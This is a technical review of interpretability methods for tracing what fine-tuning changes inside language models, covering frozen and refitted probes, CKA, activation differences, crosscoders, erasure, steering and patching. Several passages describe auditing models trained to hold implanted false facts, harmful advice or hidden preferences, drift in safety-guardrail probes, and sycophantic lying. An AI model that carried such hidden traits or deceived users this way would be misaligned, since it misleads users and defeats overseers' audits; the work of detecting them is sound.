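Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The fine-tuning tasks included judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2). They then fitted linear probes for three properties, including whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. The probes read either the activation at a special first token or the mean activation over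 the sentence.

After grammar training, the probe for swapped words improved by an average of 5.35 percentage points in RoBERTa's upper layers when it used the first token, but by only 1.74 points when it used the mean activation. The improved first-token probe was also not significantly better than a mean-activation probe on the model before fine-tuning. Mosbach and colleagues found that the first token's attention had spread over more of the sentence in the last three layers. Fine-tuning may therefore have collected information at the first token that was already present elsewhere, rather than teaching RoBERTa more about word order.

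Sentiment training lowered the same probe's accuracy by 7.22 points at the first token and by 4.87 points with the mean across tokens. Because both fell, the information is less likely to have just moved between positions. The fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting missing words, more so after sentiment training than after grammar training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the models had lost the information about word order or still held it in a form that a linear probe could not read. They urged caution about interpreting gains or losses in probe accuracy as changes in a model's linguistic knowledge.

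Probe accuracy can also change little when a representation changes a lot. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) studied the layout of activations directly by grouping them into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. In the smallest BERT model, the parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging and 20 afterwards. The accuracy of a small nonlinear probe, refitted each time, rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%.

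In the larger BERT-base, the labels for most tasks were already linearly separable, yet fine-tuning still pushed them further apart. It could also bring the labels of another task closer together. For example, part-of-speech tagging puts all prepositions in one class, and fine-tuning on it reduced the distances between prepositions with different functions. A probe's score for these functions fell from 87.75% to 83.24%, whereas fine-tuning on a related preposition task instead raised it to 88.53%. But even in the upper layers, the distances between a task's labels after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 with the original distances.

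Zhou and Srikumar are cautious for different reasons. Their results cover only English BERT models, and they have no theory that connects distances between labels to generalisation. They also found that the layouts of training and test examples became less alike after fine-tuning. The layouts differed most in one of the smaller models on a preposition task, where the correlation between them fell from 0.82 to 0.44 and accuracy fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. This was the only case where fine-tuning on a task lowered accuracy on that same task, so they drew no firm conclusion from it. But it suggests that neat clusters in the training data may be a poor guide to new inputs.

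### Keeping the old probe

A probe refitted to each model adapts to that model's representation. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe's success therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning shifted the representation or left it unchanged. To detect a shift, a researcher can train a probe on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the fine-tuned model's activations.

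A toy example shows how the two probes can disagree. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that in the base model true statements cluster tightly around (1, 0) and false ones around (−1, 0). The base probe has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it calls a statement true if the first number is positive. Fine-tuning might then do any of the following:

| Change | True | False | Frozen probe: accuracy | Frozen probe: AUC | Refitted probe: accuracy |
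|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | (0.87, 0.5) | (−0.87, −0.5) | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 100% |
| Shift by 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 0) | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| Merger | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

After a 90° rotation, the frozen probe performs at chance, although truth is as easy to read as before. After the shift, it still scores every true statement above every false one, but all the scores are now above its threshold. Subtracting the new average activation, (2, 0), would fix this without refitting the probe. The merger is the only change that makes both probes fail.

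Real models show milder versions of these changes. Tsatsos applied frozen probes for harmful requests to two successors of each base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on a stronger model's outputs. The direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions for unrelated properties, such as prompt length, rotated by similar amounts. A large angle between two models' directions therefore doesn't show that an old probe has stopped working.

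Thresholds seem to be more fragile. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a model update after which refitting the probe hardly changed the AUC, but the frozen threshold no longer gave the intended false-alarm rate. This resembles the shift in the toy example. The paper also cites a study by Duan in which frozen probes did lose AUC, and retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

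Refitting doesn't always recover so much. Ravulapalli and Chadha tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through reinforcement learning on code. The frozen probe's accuracy at reading which task belonged to which entity fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of refitted probes fell to 0.792. About half of the frozen probe's loss came from its poor fit to the later model. The rest may reflect information that was lost or that changed into a form a linear probe can't read.

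Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, tested a frozen truth probe for drift before relying on it. They trained models on synthetic documents that treat an invented company and its AI assistant, PRISM-4, as real. They gave some models this training after chat training. For others, they used a method called grafting, in which they trained a LoRA update on the pretrained model and then added it to the chat model.

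They fitted the probe on the unmodified chat model with 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. It separated its training statements perfectly in Qwen3-14B. When they left one of the four subjects out of the fitting and tested on it, the average AUC was 0.947. They then applied the frozen probe to the trained models, using statements that had nothing to do with the invented company. The AUCs, averaged over four versions of the training, were:

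| Qwen3-14B | Plain statement | Chat, no system prompt | Chat, PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| Trained directly | 0.98 | 0.899 | 0.871 |

Direct training lowered the probe's score by about 0.02 on plain statements and 0.08 to 0.10 in chat, so testing only plain statements would have shown little drift. This pattern didn't hold for one version of Llama-3.3-70B, where the probe scored 0.909 on plain statements and 0.940 in chat without a system prompt after direct training. Without refitted probes for comparison, we can't tell how much of the drift comes from movement in the representation. The drift complicates any reading of an implanted fact, since a change in the probe's output could come from its poorer fit to the new model.

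### Changing the format

We can also run this comparison across input formats while keeping the model fixed. For the invented biographies, we could fit a probe at the last token of statements like "Anya Briar Forger was born in", then test it at the end of questions about other people's birth cities. We would compare it with a second probe fitted on questions. If the statement probe works on questions, the same directions encode the city in both formats. If only the question probe works, the city is readable in both formats but along different directions. If both fail on questions, a linear probe can't find the city at that layer and position, though it may be readable at another.

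Recent tests mostly concern truth in general, and their results are mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes fitted on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, although they were weaker on "or" for several topics. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes fitted on statements worked quite well on short conversations that end in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones where the lie came earlier. The model has told a lie in both cases, so the failure may have more to do with where in the conversation the probe is applied than with whether the model represents the lie.

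How well a probe transfers also depends on the prompt. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on arithmetic and tested them on factual statements. A probe trained on one arithmetic task reached an AUC of 0.96 on the factual statements, while a probe trained on another transferred only weakly. When the prompt told the model to judge whether the statement was true, the AUCs rose to 1.0 and 0.96 respectively. Even with such instructions, the probes failed on harder tasks.

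A probe can even rank false items above true ones when it is applied to a new kind of data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying in Llama-3.3-70B scored an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. An example with two coordinates shows how both results can occur. Suppose that in statement format, true items are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), while in question format, true items are at (1, −2) and false ones at (−1, 2). A probe fitted on statements has weights proportional to (1, 2). It gives true questions a score of 1 − 4 = −3 and false ones +3, so it ranks every pair wrongly. A probe fitted on both formats relies on the first coordinate and classifies every item correctly. A probe's failure to transfer from one format to another therefore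 doesn't rule out a shared direction.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also reports that probes transferred much better in base models than in chat models between ordinary truth and sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The two directions were also more similar in the base models, which suggests that chat training moved them apart.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the property. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation in Gemma-3-27B-IT and tested them on other kinds:

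| Property | AUC on other kinds, generated conversations | AUC on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply is harmful | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The probes for instruction-following performed close to chance on real conversations of a kind they hadn't been trained on. When Checkervarty trained them on real examples of every kind, they reached 0.98, so the property was readable from the activations even where the first probes had failed, though the model may not use it.

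## How can you find what fine-tuning changed inside a model?

A probe can find only a property that a researcher has thought to label. A probe for birth cities, for example, won't show that the same fine-tuning also made the model refuse more requests. Researchers can look for changes they haven't named in advance by model diffing, which means running the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and comparing their activations. The result can be as coarse as one number per layer or as detailed as a list of thousands of features.

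### One number per layer

The usual score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. To compute it, we record both models' activations at one layer for the same n inputs. The base model's activations form the rows of a matrix X and the fine-tuned model's form the rows of Y. We subtract the mean from every column. Linear CKA is then

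CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes it as the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices. Each of these lists the dot products φ(x) · φ(x′) between all pairs of inputs in one model. The score is therefore high if inputs that are similar in one model are also similar in the other.

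Suppose that the base model represents four inputs as (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two features are uncorrelated and equally large. XᵀX has 4 in both diagonal places and 0 elsewhere, so its size is √(16 + 16) = 5.66. Two kinds of fine-tuning would have these effects:

| Change | ‖YᵀX‖² | ‖YᵀY‖ | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the second feature | 16 | 4 | 16 / (5.66 × 4) = 0.71 |
| Triple the first feature | 144 + 16 = 160 | √(36² + 4²) = 36.2 | 160 / (5.66 × 36.2) = 0.78 |

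Deleting a feature and tripling one give similar CKA scores, even though deleting destroys half the information about the inputs and tripling destroys none. CKA can also stay near 1 when information is lost. If the second feature starts at a tenth of the first one's size, deleting it leaves CKA at 0.99995, although a probe for that feature would then do no better than chance. A fact about one invented person probably accounts for very little of the variation in a model's activations, so a score near 1 can't rule out that fine-tuning added or removed it.

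A score that stays the same under every invertible linear change of the activations doesn't depend on how large each feature is, which we might want. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score gives the same result for any representation with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it would need more than 4,096 inputs to tell two models apart. CKA avoids this problem because the only linear changes that leave it the same are rotations and scaling all the features equally.

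Centring the columns also removes any constant shift. In the toy example with true and false statements, rotating the activations by 90° or shifting them by 2 cut the frozen probe's accuracy to 50%. CKA is exactly 1 in both cases, so it behaves more like a refitted probe than a frozen one.

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), an early study of language models, used representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA. It computed the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, drawn from a set of 5,000, in the original BERT and in a fine-tuned BERT, then correlated the two sets of values. On Wikipedia sentences, most of the change was in the top few of the 12 layers. After fine-tuning on the inference test MNLI, the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84. A model fine-tuned to answer questions about passages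 stayed close to the original through layer 7, while one fine-tuned to parse sentences began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

A similarity score doesn't measure whether a change matters for the task, so Merchant and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning with some of the lower layers frozen. Accuracy on MNLI barely dropped until they froze the last two layers as well, which is consistent with the similarity scores.

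They also found that the fine-tuned models changed much more on text from their own training task than on Wikipedia sentences. MNLI inputs are pairs of sentences, so they differ from Wikipedia sentences in format as well as content, but the trend was similar when the inputs contained only the first sentence of each pair. This is a good reason to compute similarity separately for each input format, since a single score over mixed text could hide a change that occurs in documents but not in questions.

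### Subtracting the activations

A similarity score says how much a layer changed but not in what direction. For that, we can subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, at the same layer ℓ and position j of the same text:

δ(ℓ, j) = h_ft(ℓ, j) − h_base(ℓ, j).

Averaging δ over many texts cancels what varies between texts and leaves the change they share. In the toy example, the average difference after the shift is (2, 0), the shift itself. After a rotation or the merger, the average is zero because the changes to true and false statements cancel.

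Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, averaged the middle-layer differences over 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, using only the first five tokens of each. They interpreted the averages in two main ways. First, they used a tool called Patchscope, which inserts an average into a prompt that would otherwise make the model repeat a word, and records which words the model predicts instead. Second, they used the average as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to every position while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests.

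In a small Gemma model trained on false claims about baking, Patchscope produced words such as "Culinary". When researchers steered the model and asked it for a joke, it began to write instructions for baking a cake. The web text used in the analysis had nothing to do with cakes, so the training had evidently moved the model's activations towards baking on every kind of input.

They tested 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, and six had learned a word-guessing game. The last had trained on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. An agent built on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had trained on, and a second model graded its description from 1 to 5:

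| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, no prompts to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No differences, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a model trained on false facts, a grade of 2 required only the general topic. So the agent could usually tell that the training was about baking, but could much less often identify the false claims about baking. An average difference is the same vector for every input, so it can hardly specify which of several people was born in which city.

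Ordinary fine-tuning may not leave such traces, because they could come from the narrowness of the training set. Every document in a narrow set is about the same thing, so a model can lower its loss by treating any text as if it were about that thing. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by running both models side by side and resetting the fine-tuned model's activations to the base model's values along the direction of the average difference. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its training documents. On ordinary web text, a Qwen and a Llama model got better, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. A Gemma model got slightly worse, but resetting other directions had about the same effect.

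They then mixed ordinary text into the training data. Even one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data. This loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a model can learn facts without leaving an obvious trace in its average activations. Chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A clear trace may therefore depend as much on how uniform the training data were as on how much the model learned from them.

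The same subtraction can serve as a fingerprint of a whole model. In *Delta Activations*, Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences at the last token of the last layer over five generic instructions that contained no real task. They fine-tuned 15 copies of each of three base models, training each copy on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense or code. The fingerprints averaged 0.614 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well copies from the same field group together, compared with −0.043 for the LoRA weights themselves. However, each field had only one dataset, split into three parts, so the groups may reflect the form of the datasets as well as their subjects.

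Fingerprints are also roughly additive. The fingerprint of a model trained on both mathematics and code had a similarity of 0.73 to the sum of the separate mathematics and code fingerprints, compared with 0.70 to the mathematics fingerprint alone and 0.27 to the code fingerprint alone.

### Splitting activations into features

Fine-tuning may change many features at once, and an average difference adds all of these changes together. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. These rest on the hypothesis that a model fits in more feature directions than it has dimensions by using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions. It first turns an activation a into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

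f = ReLU(W a + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant vector. Training minimises the error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the size of the entries in f. Each entry is a latent, and researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most. A latent may or may not match a feature that the model really uses.

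One way to study fine-tuning is to train the autoencoder on the base model, freeze it and apply it to both models, much like a frozen probe with thousands of outputs. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, using autoencoders that Google had trained on it. The starting point was the instruction-tuned version of the model, which Chopra fine-tuned separately on four tasks, adjusting all its weights. After 2,000 training examples from MNLI, the cosine similarities between the two models, averaged over 100 test items, were:

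| Layer (of 26) | Activations | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The other tasks (mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools) showed the same contrast. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a substantial change in meaning.

The two columns can differ this much because a large component that barely varies across inputs can dominate the similarity between raw activations. Suppose an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), where the first number is nearly the same for every input. The cosine similarity is 100/101, or 0.99. An autoencoder can store the constant 10 in c, and its latents would then go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. High similarity between raw activations is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

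But the latents can also exaggerate a change. In these autoencoders, a latent stays at zero until it passes a threshold, so a tiny change may switch it off completely. To judge how much of the fall to 0.557 matters, one would have to compare it with the effect of a random change of the same size.

Some of Chopra's further claims rest on few features. To find what fine-tuning disrupts, Chopra extracted the main directions of change, moved the original activations along each one, and counted the autoencoder features that switched on or off. Safety training was the only task that seemed to disrupt more features in layer 7 (30) than in layer 22 (10). However, Chopra looked up the ten most affected features for each unusually disruptive direction, and safety training had three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. The totals therefore appear to reflect the number of directions rather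 than the number of features that changed. After MNLI training, features for computer code made up 40% of the disrupted features in layer 22, but this was four out of ten. The results also come from a single small model and one set of autoencoders.

A more basic limitation of a frozen autoencoder is that it learned its directions before the fine-tuning, so it can only represent anything new as a combination of old features or leave it out.

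### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of both models and computes a single list of latents f. Every latent i has two directions, d_i(base) and d_i(ft), and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild each model's activation from the same list. Training minimises

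‖a_base − â_base‖² + ‖a_ft − â_ft‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ · (‖d_i(base)‖ + ‖d_i(ft)‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, its base direction costs something and contributes nothing, so training shrinks that direction to zero. After training, we can therefore sort the latents by the ratio

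R_i = ‖d_i(ft)‖ / (‖d_i(base)‖ + ‖d_i(ft)‖).

A ratio near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, one near 1 marks it as specific to the fine-tuned model, and one near 0 as specific to the base model. (An alternative, in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two models' activations.)

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model and the rest shared. The researchers could not readily interpret most of the model-specific latents. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a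 new way here.

### When shared features look new

A feature with a ratio of 1 isn't necessarily new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the fine-tuned model.

The first is complete shrinkage. Imagine a feature that has strength 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, so that the correct ratio is 1/1.2 = 0.83. Let λ be 0.5, and let u and v be the lengths of the two directions when the latent has value 1. Training then minimises

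(1 − u)² + (0.2 − v)² + 0.5 · (u + v).

The best u is 0.75. Raising v from zero reduces the error at a rate of at most 0.4 but increases the penalty at a rate of 0.5, so the best v is 0. The ratio is therefore 1, even though the feature is present in both models.

The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can represent a feature with one shared latent, or with one latent for the base model and another for the fine-tuned model that always activate together. Both solutions give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, because the penalty adds up the lengths of the decoder vectors. If training finds the second solution, a feature that both models share looks like one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it created.

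To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model and fit the multiple of it that best matches each model's activations. The ratio of the base model's multiple to the fine-tuned model's should be near 0 for a truly specific latent and near 1 for a fully shared one. The ratio is correctly 0.2 in the shrinkage example.

They also replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does not directly penalize the length of a direction, and it discourages duplicate latents because only a limited number can be active.

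On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the crosscoder with the penalty found 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model, and most failed the test. BatchTopK found fewer, but most passed. Minder and colleagues then used a form of activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with others and observes the output. They added selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that looked most specific to the chat model, the half with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. In the crosscoder with the penalty, latents with higher ratios did no better than the rest.

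Several of the chat-specific latents were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user and another to questions about the model's own experiences. About 40% of all the chat-specific latents were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's, so a good part of what chat training added appears at these tokens, which exist only in the chat format.

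The crosscoders still missed a lot. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activations they failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed. They also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that the fine-tuned model now uses on different inputs.

The dictionary's limited size creates a bias in the opposite direction. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when there isn't room for every feature, features that belong to one model are less likely to get their own latents. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In simulations with known features, this pattern appeared only when the dictionary was too small. A model-specific latent then apparently has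 to cover several features to reduce the error enough to be included.

To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with the same direction in both models and a much lower penalty. These shared latents captured much of what the models have in common, and most of the model-specific latents became interpretable. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further by reserving separate parts of the dictionary for each model. In simulations, their version recovered more of the features truly specific to one model, but usually also produced more false alarms.

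### A crosscoder for small changes

Narrow fine-tuning makes the size problem worse, because the changes are small and contribute little to the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a third error term for the difference between the models:

‖(a_ft − a_base) − Σᵢ fᵢ · (d_i(ft) − d_i(base))‖²,

where the sum leaves out the 20% of latents that they reserve for shared features. The other latents therefore have to account for the difference. To make the difference larger, they also include text in which one of the two models has answered a general prompt, and run both models on it.

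They tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with false facts, harmful advice, a word-guessing game or a hidden preference for cats. For each one, they took the three latents with the highest ratios. The method succeeded if steering with at least one of them changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it most had to do with the training:

| Method | Models with a relevant latent (of 10) |
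|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK, budget of 200 latents | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, budget of 400 latents | 4 |

The ten successes varied in strength. For the model that preferred cats, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on general prompts and worked clearly only when the prompt asked about favourite animals. Simple activation differences with an interactive agent also earned a higher grade than Delta-Crosscoder on this model. The two approaches earned similar grades on the other three kinds of model, so Delta-Crosscoder's added complexity did not make the training easier to identify. It does, however, provide separate latents that a researcher can examine and alter one at a time.

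A method designed to find small differences might also produce false ones. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and all the ratios for the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. By default, they included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder. An outside auditor might not have that data, but the researchers report similar results without it.

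All ten models had narrow fine-tuning, which leaves a strong constant trace, so the results may not carry over to broader fine-tuning. The latents were also quite coarse. In the model trained on false baking facts, a single latent accounted for most of the effect of fine-tuning. The texts that most strongly activated it mentioned cake, butter, sugar and eggs, as well as 450°F, the false oven temperature. Steering with this latent made the original model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. But one latent for a whole collection of documents can't show how the model stores each claim, or whether it would retrieve the claim from the same place if the question were asked in another form.

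## How can you tell whether a model uses what it encodes?

Probes and crosscoders only observe a model's activations. To test whether the model's answers depend on what those activations encode, researchers intervene by erasing a property, pushing activations along a direction, or swapping activations or whole layers between two models. Each of these interventions can give a convincing but misleading result.

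### Erasing a property

Suppose that a probe reads a property along the direction w. Projection removes the part of an activation h that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (w · h / w · w) w.

To test whether a model uses what a linear probe finds, you can remove the probe's direction w from the model's activation h. If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this leaves (0, 4), which has no component along w for the probe to detect. If the model then does worse at its task, its later layers were probably relying on something in that direction.

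In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from BERT's representations and measured how well it still predicted words. Removing one probe's direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to find the same property, so they kept fitting probes and removing their directions until none did better than guessing the most common label. Their probe for the beginnings of phrases had been 85.1% accurate, but when they erased this information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing broad parts of speech lowered it to 61.9%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property harmed word prediction.

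These erasures took place just before BERT's output. A property that doesn't matter there may still matter in an earlier layer, which is how Elazar and colleagues explain the result for phrases.

Erasure can also remove too much. Any damage to the activations may hurt the model, so the fair comparison is with removing the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran part of the experiment with this control. They compared the repeated probes with mean projection, which removes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. BERT's accuracy at predicting words, originally 94.1%, fell to:

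| Erased property | Repeated probes | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, the repeated probes did less damage than random removal, so they give no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Erasing grammatical relations this way took 779 projections, and BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, so hardly anything can have survived. Mean projection took 41 projections. Erasing each property with it did more damage than random removal, but the loss for grammatical relations was 15 points, compared with 85 for the repeated probes.

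### Steering outside the normal range

Steering adds a multiple of some direction to a model's activations. If adding a "born in Chicago" direction to the activation at Anya's name makes the model answer "Chicago", then the later layers respond to that direction. But they may not rely on it when the model runs without steering.

One reason is that an intervention can create activations that the model never produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc, even though both original points are in it. Real interventions can move activations much further, since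 some experiments multiply a feature by up to 15.

Shifting activations away from their normal range does no harm if it doesn't affect the later layers. But the shift may activate a pathway that normal inputs don't, and that pathway may produce exactly the answer the researcher hoped for. Grant and colleagues found such shifts in three common methods, though they stress that a shift alone doesn't make a conclusion wrong.

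Another problem with steering at the position where the model forms its answer is that it adds little to what the answers already show. If the average activations for true and false statements differ there, moving from one average to the other should change the answer by about as much as the answers already differ. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a correlation of 0.91 between the change from steering and the existing difference in answers across 25 tests.

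### Swapping activations and layers between models

To patch activations between models, a researcher runs one model (the donor) on a prompt and stores its activations. The researcher then runs the other model (the recipient) on the same prompt, replacing its activations at a chosen layer and set of positions with the donor's. Barez and colleagues explain that erasure tests what happens without some information, while patching tests whether that information is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

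If a base model answers correctly once it receives the fine-tuned model's activations over Anya's name at one layer, those activations are enough for the base model's remaining layers to produce the answer. Patching shows where the difference between the models is at that layer, but the difference may have arisen elsewhere. For example, by the middle layers, the activations over a question already contain information from the text before it.

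Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. If the models don't share an origin, researchers usually have to train a small connecting layer, and that layer can make the result meaningless. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined a network trained only on plain patches of colour to a classifier of handwritten digits. The combined network sorted the colours into ten classes with 100% accuracy, while the digit classifier alone scored 99.0% on digits. The colour patches contained no digits, so the connecting layer must have learned to match each colour to a digit. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, had already suspected a similar problem because their connections worked well even between layers far apart.

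A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so researchers can usually join parts of the two without a connecting layer. The combined model may still behave in ways that neither original model does.

### Human or AI?

Laubrock applied these methods to six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions. Post-training is the series of fine-tuning stages that turns a base model into an assistant. The models had to classify German texts as written by a human or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

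Many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer, so accuracy would have shown little. Laubrock instead gave each text a score, the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text. The measure is the sensitivity d′ from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC).

Here the AUC measures how well AI texts rank above human texts, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left.

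Suppose two AI texts score −3 and −2 and two human texts score −4 and −2.5. All the scores are negative, so the model answers "human" every time. But the AI text has the higher score in three of the four AI–human pairs, so AUC is 0.75, z is 0.67 and d′ is 0.95. If we swap the labels, d′ becomes −0.95. Adding the same amount to every score could change all the answers to "AI" without changing d′. A negative d′ therefore means that the model tends to score human texts higher than AI texts, which a general preference for one answer can't cause.

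Linear probes at the last position, two thirds of the way through the layers, separated the texts well. The models' own answers didn't:

| Texts | Probes (median d′) | Base models' answers (mean d′) | Post-trained models' answers (mean d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the models were missing fairly ordinary differences in style. Several post-trained models treated long words and adjectives in the chat messages as signs of AI writing, even though the human-written messages contained more of both.

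Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average drop was 0.29, but d′ fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The average is therefore more reliable than the result for any one model.

Post-training also changed how the models used background information. When a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's score for every text rises by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models' scores rose by only 0.18 to 1.40. In five of the six post-trained models, scores rose by 3.67 to 10.93, although these models also gave more extreme scores in general.

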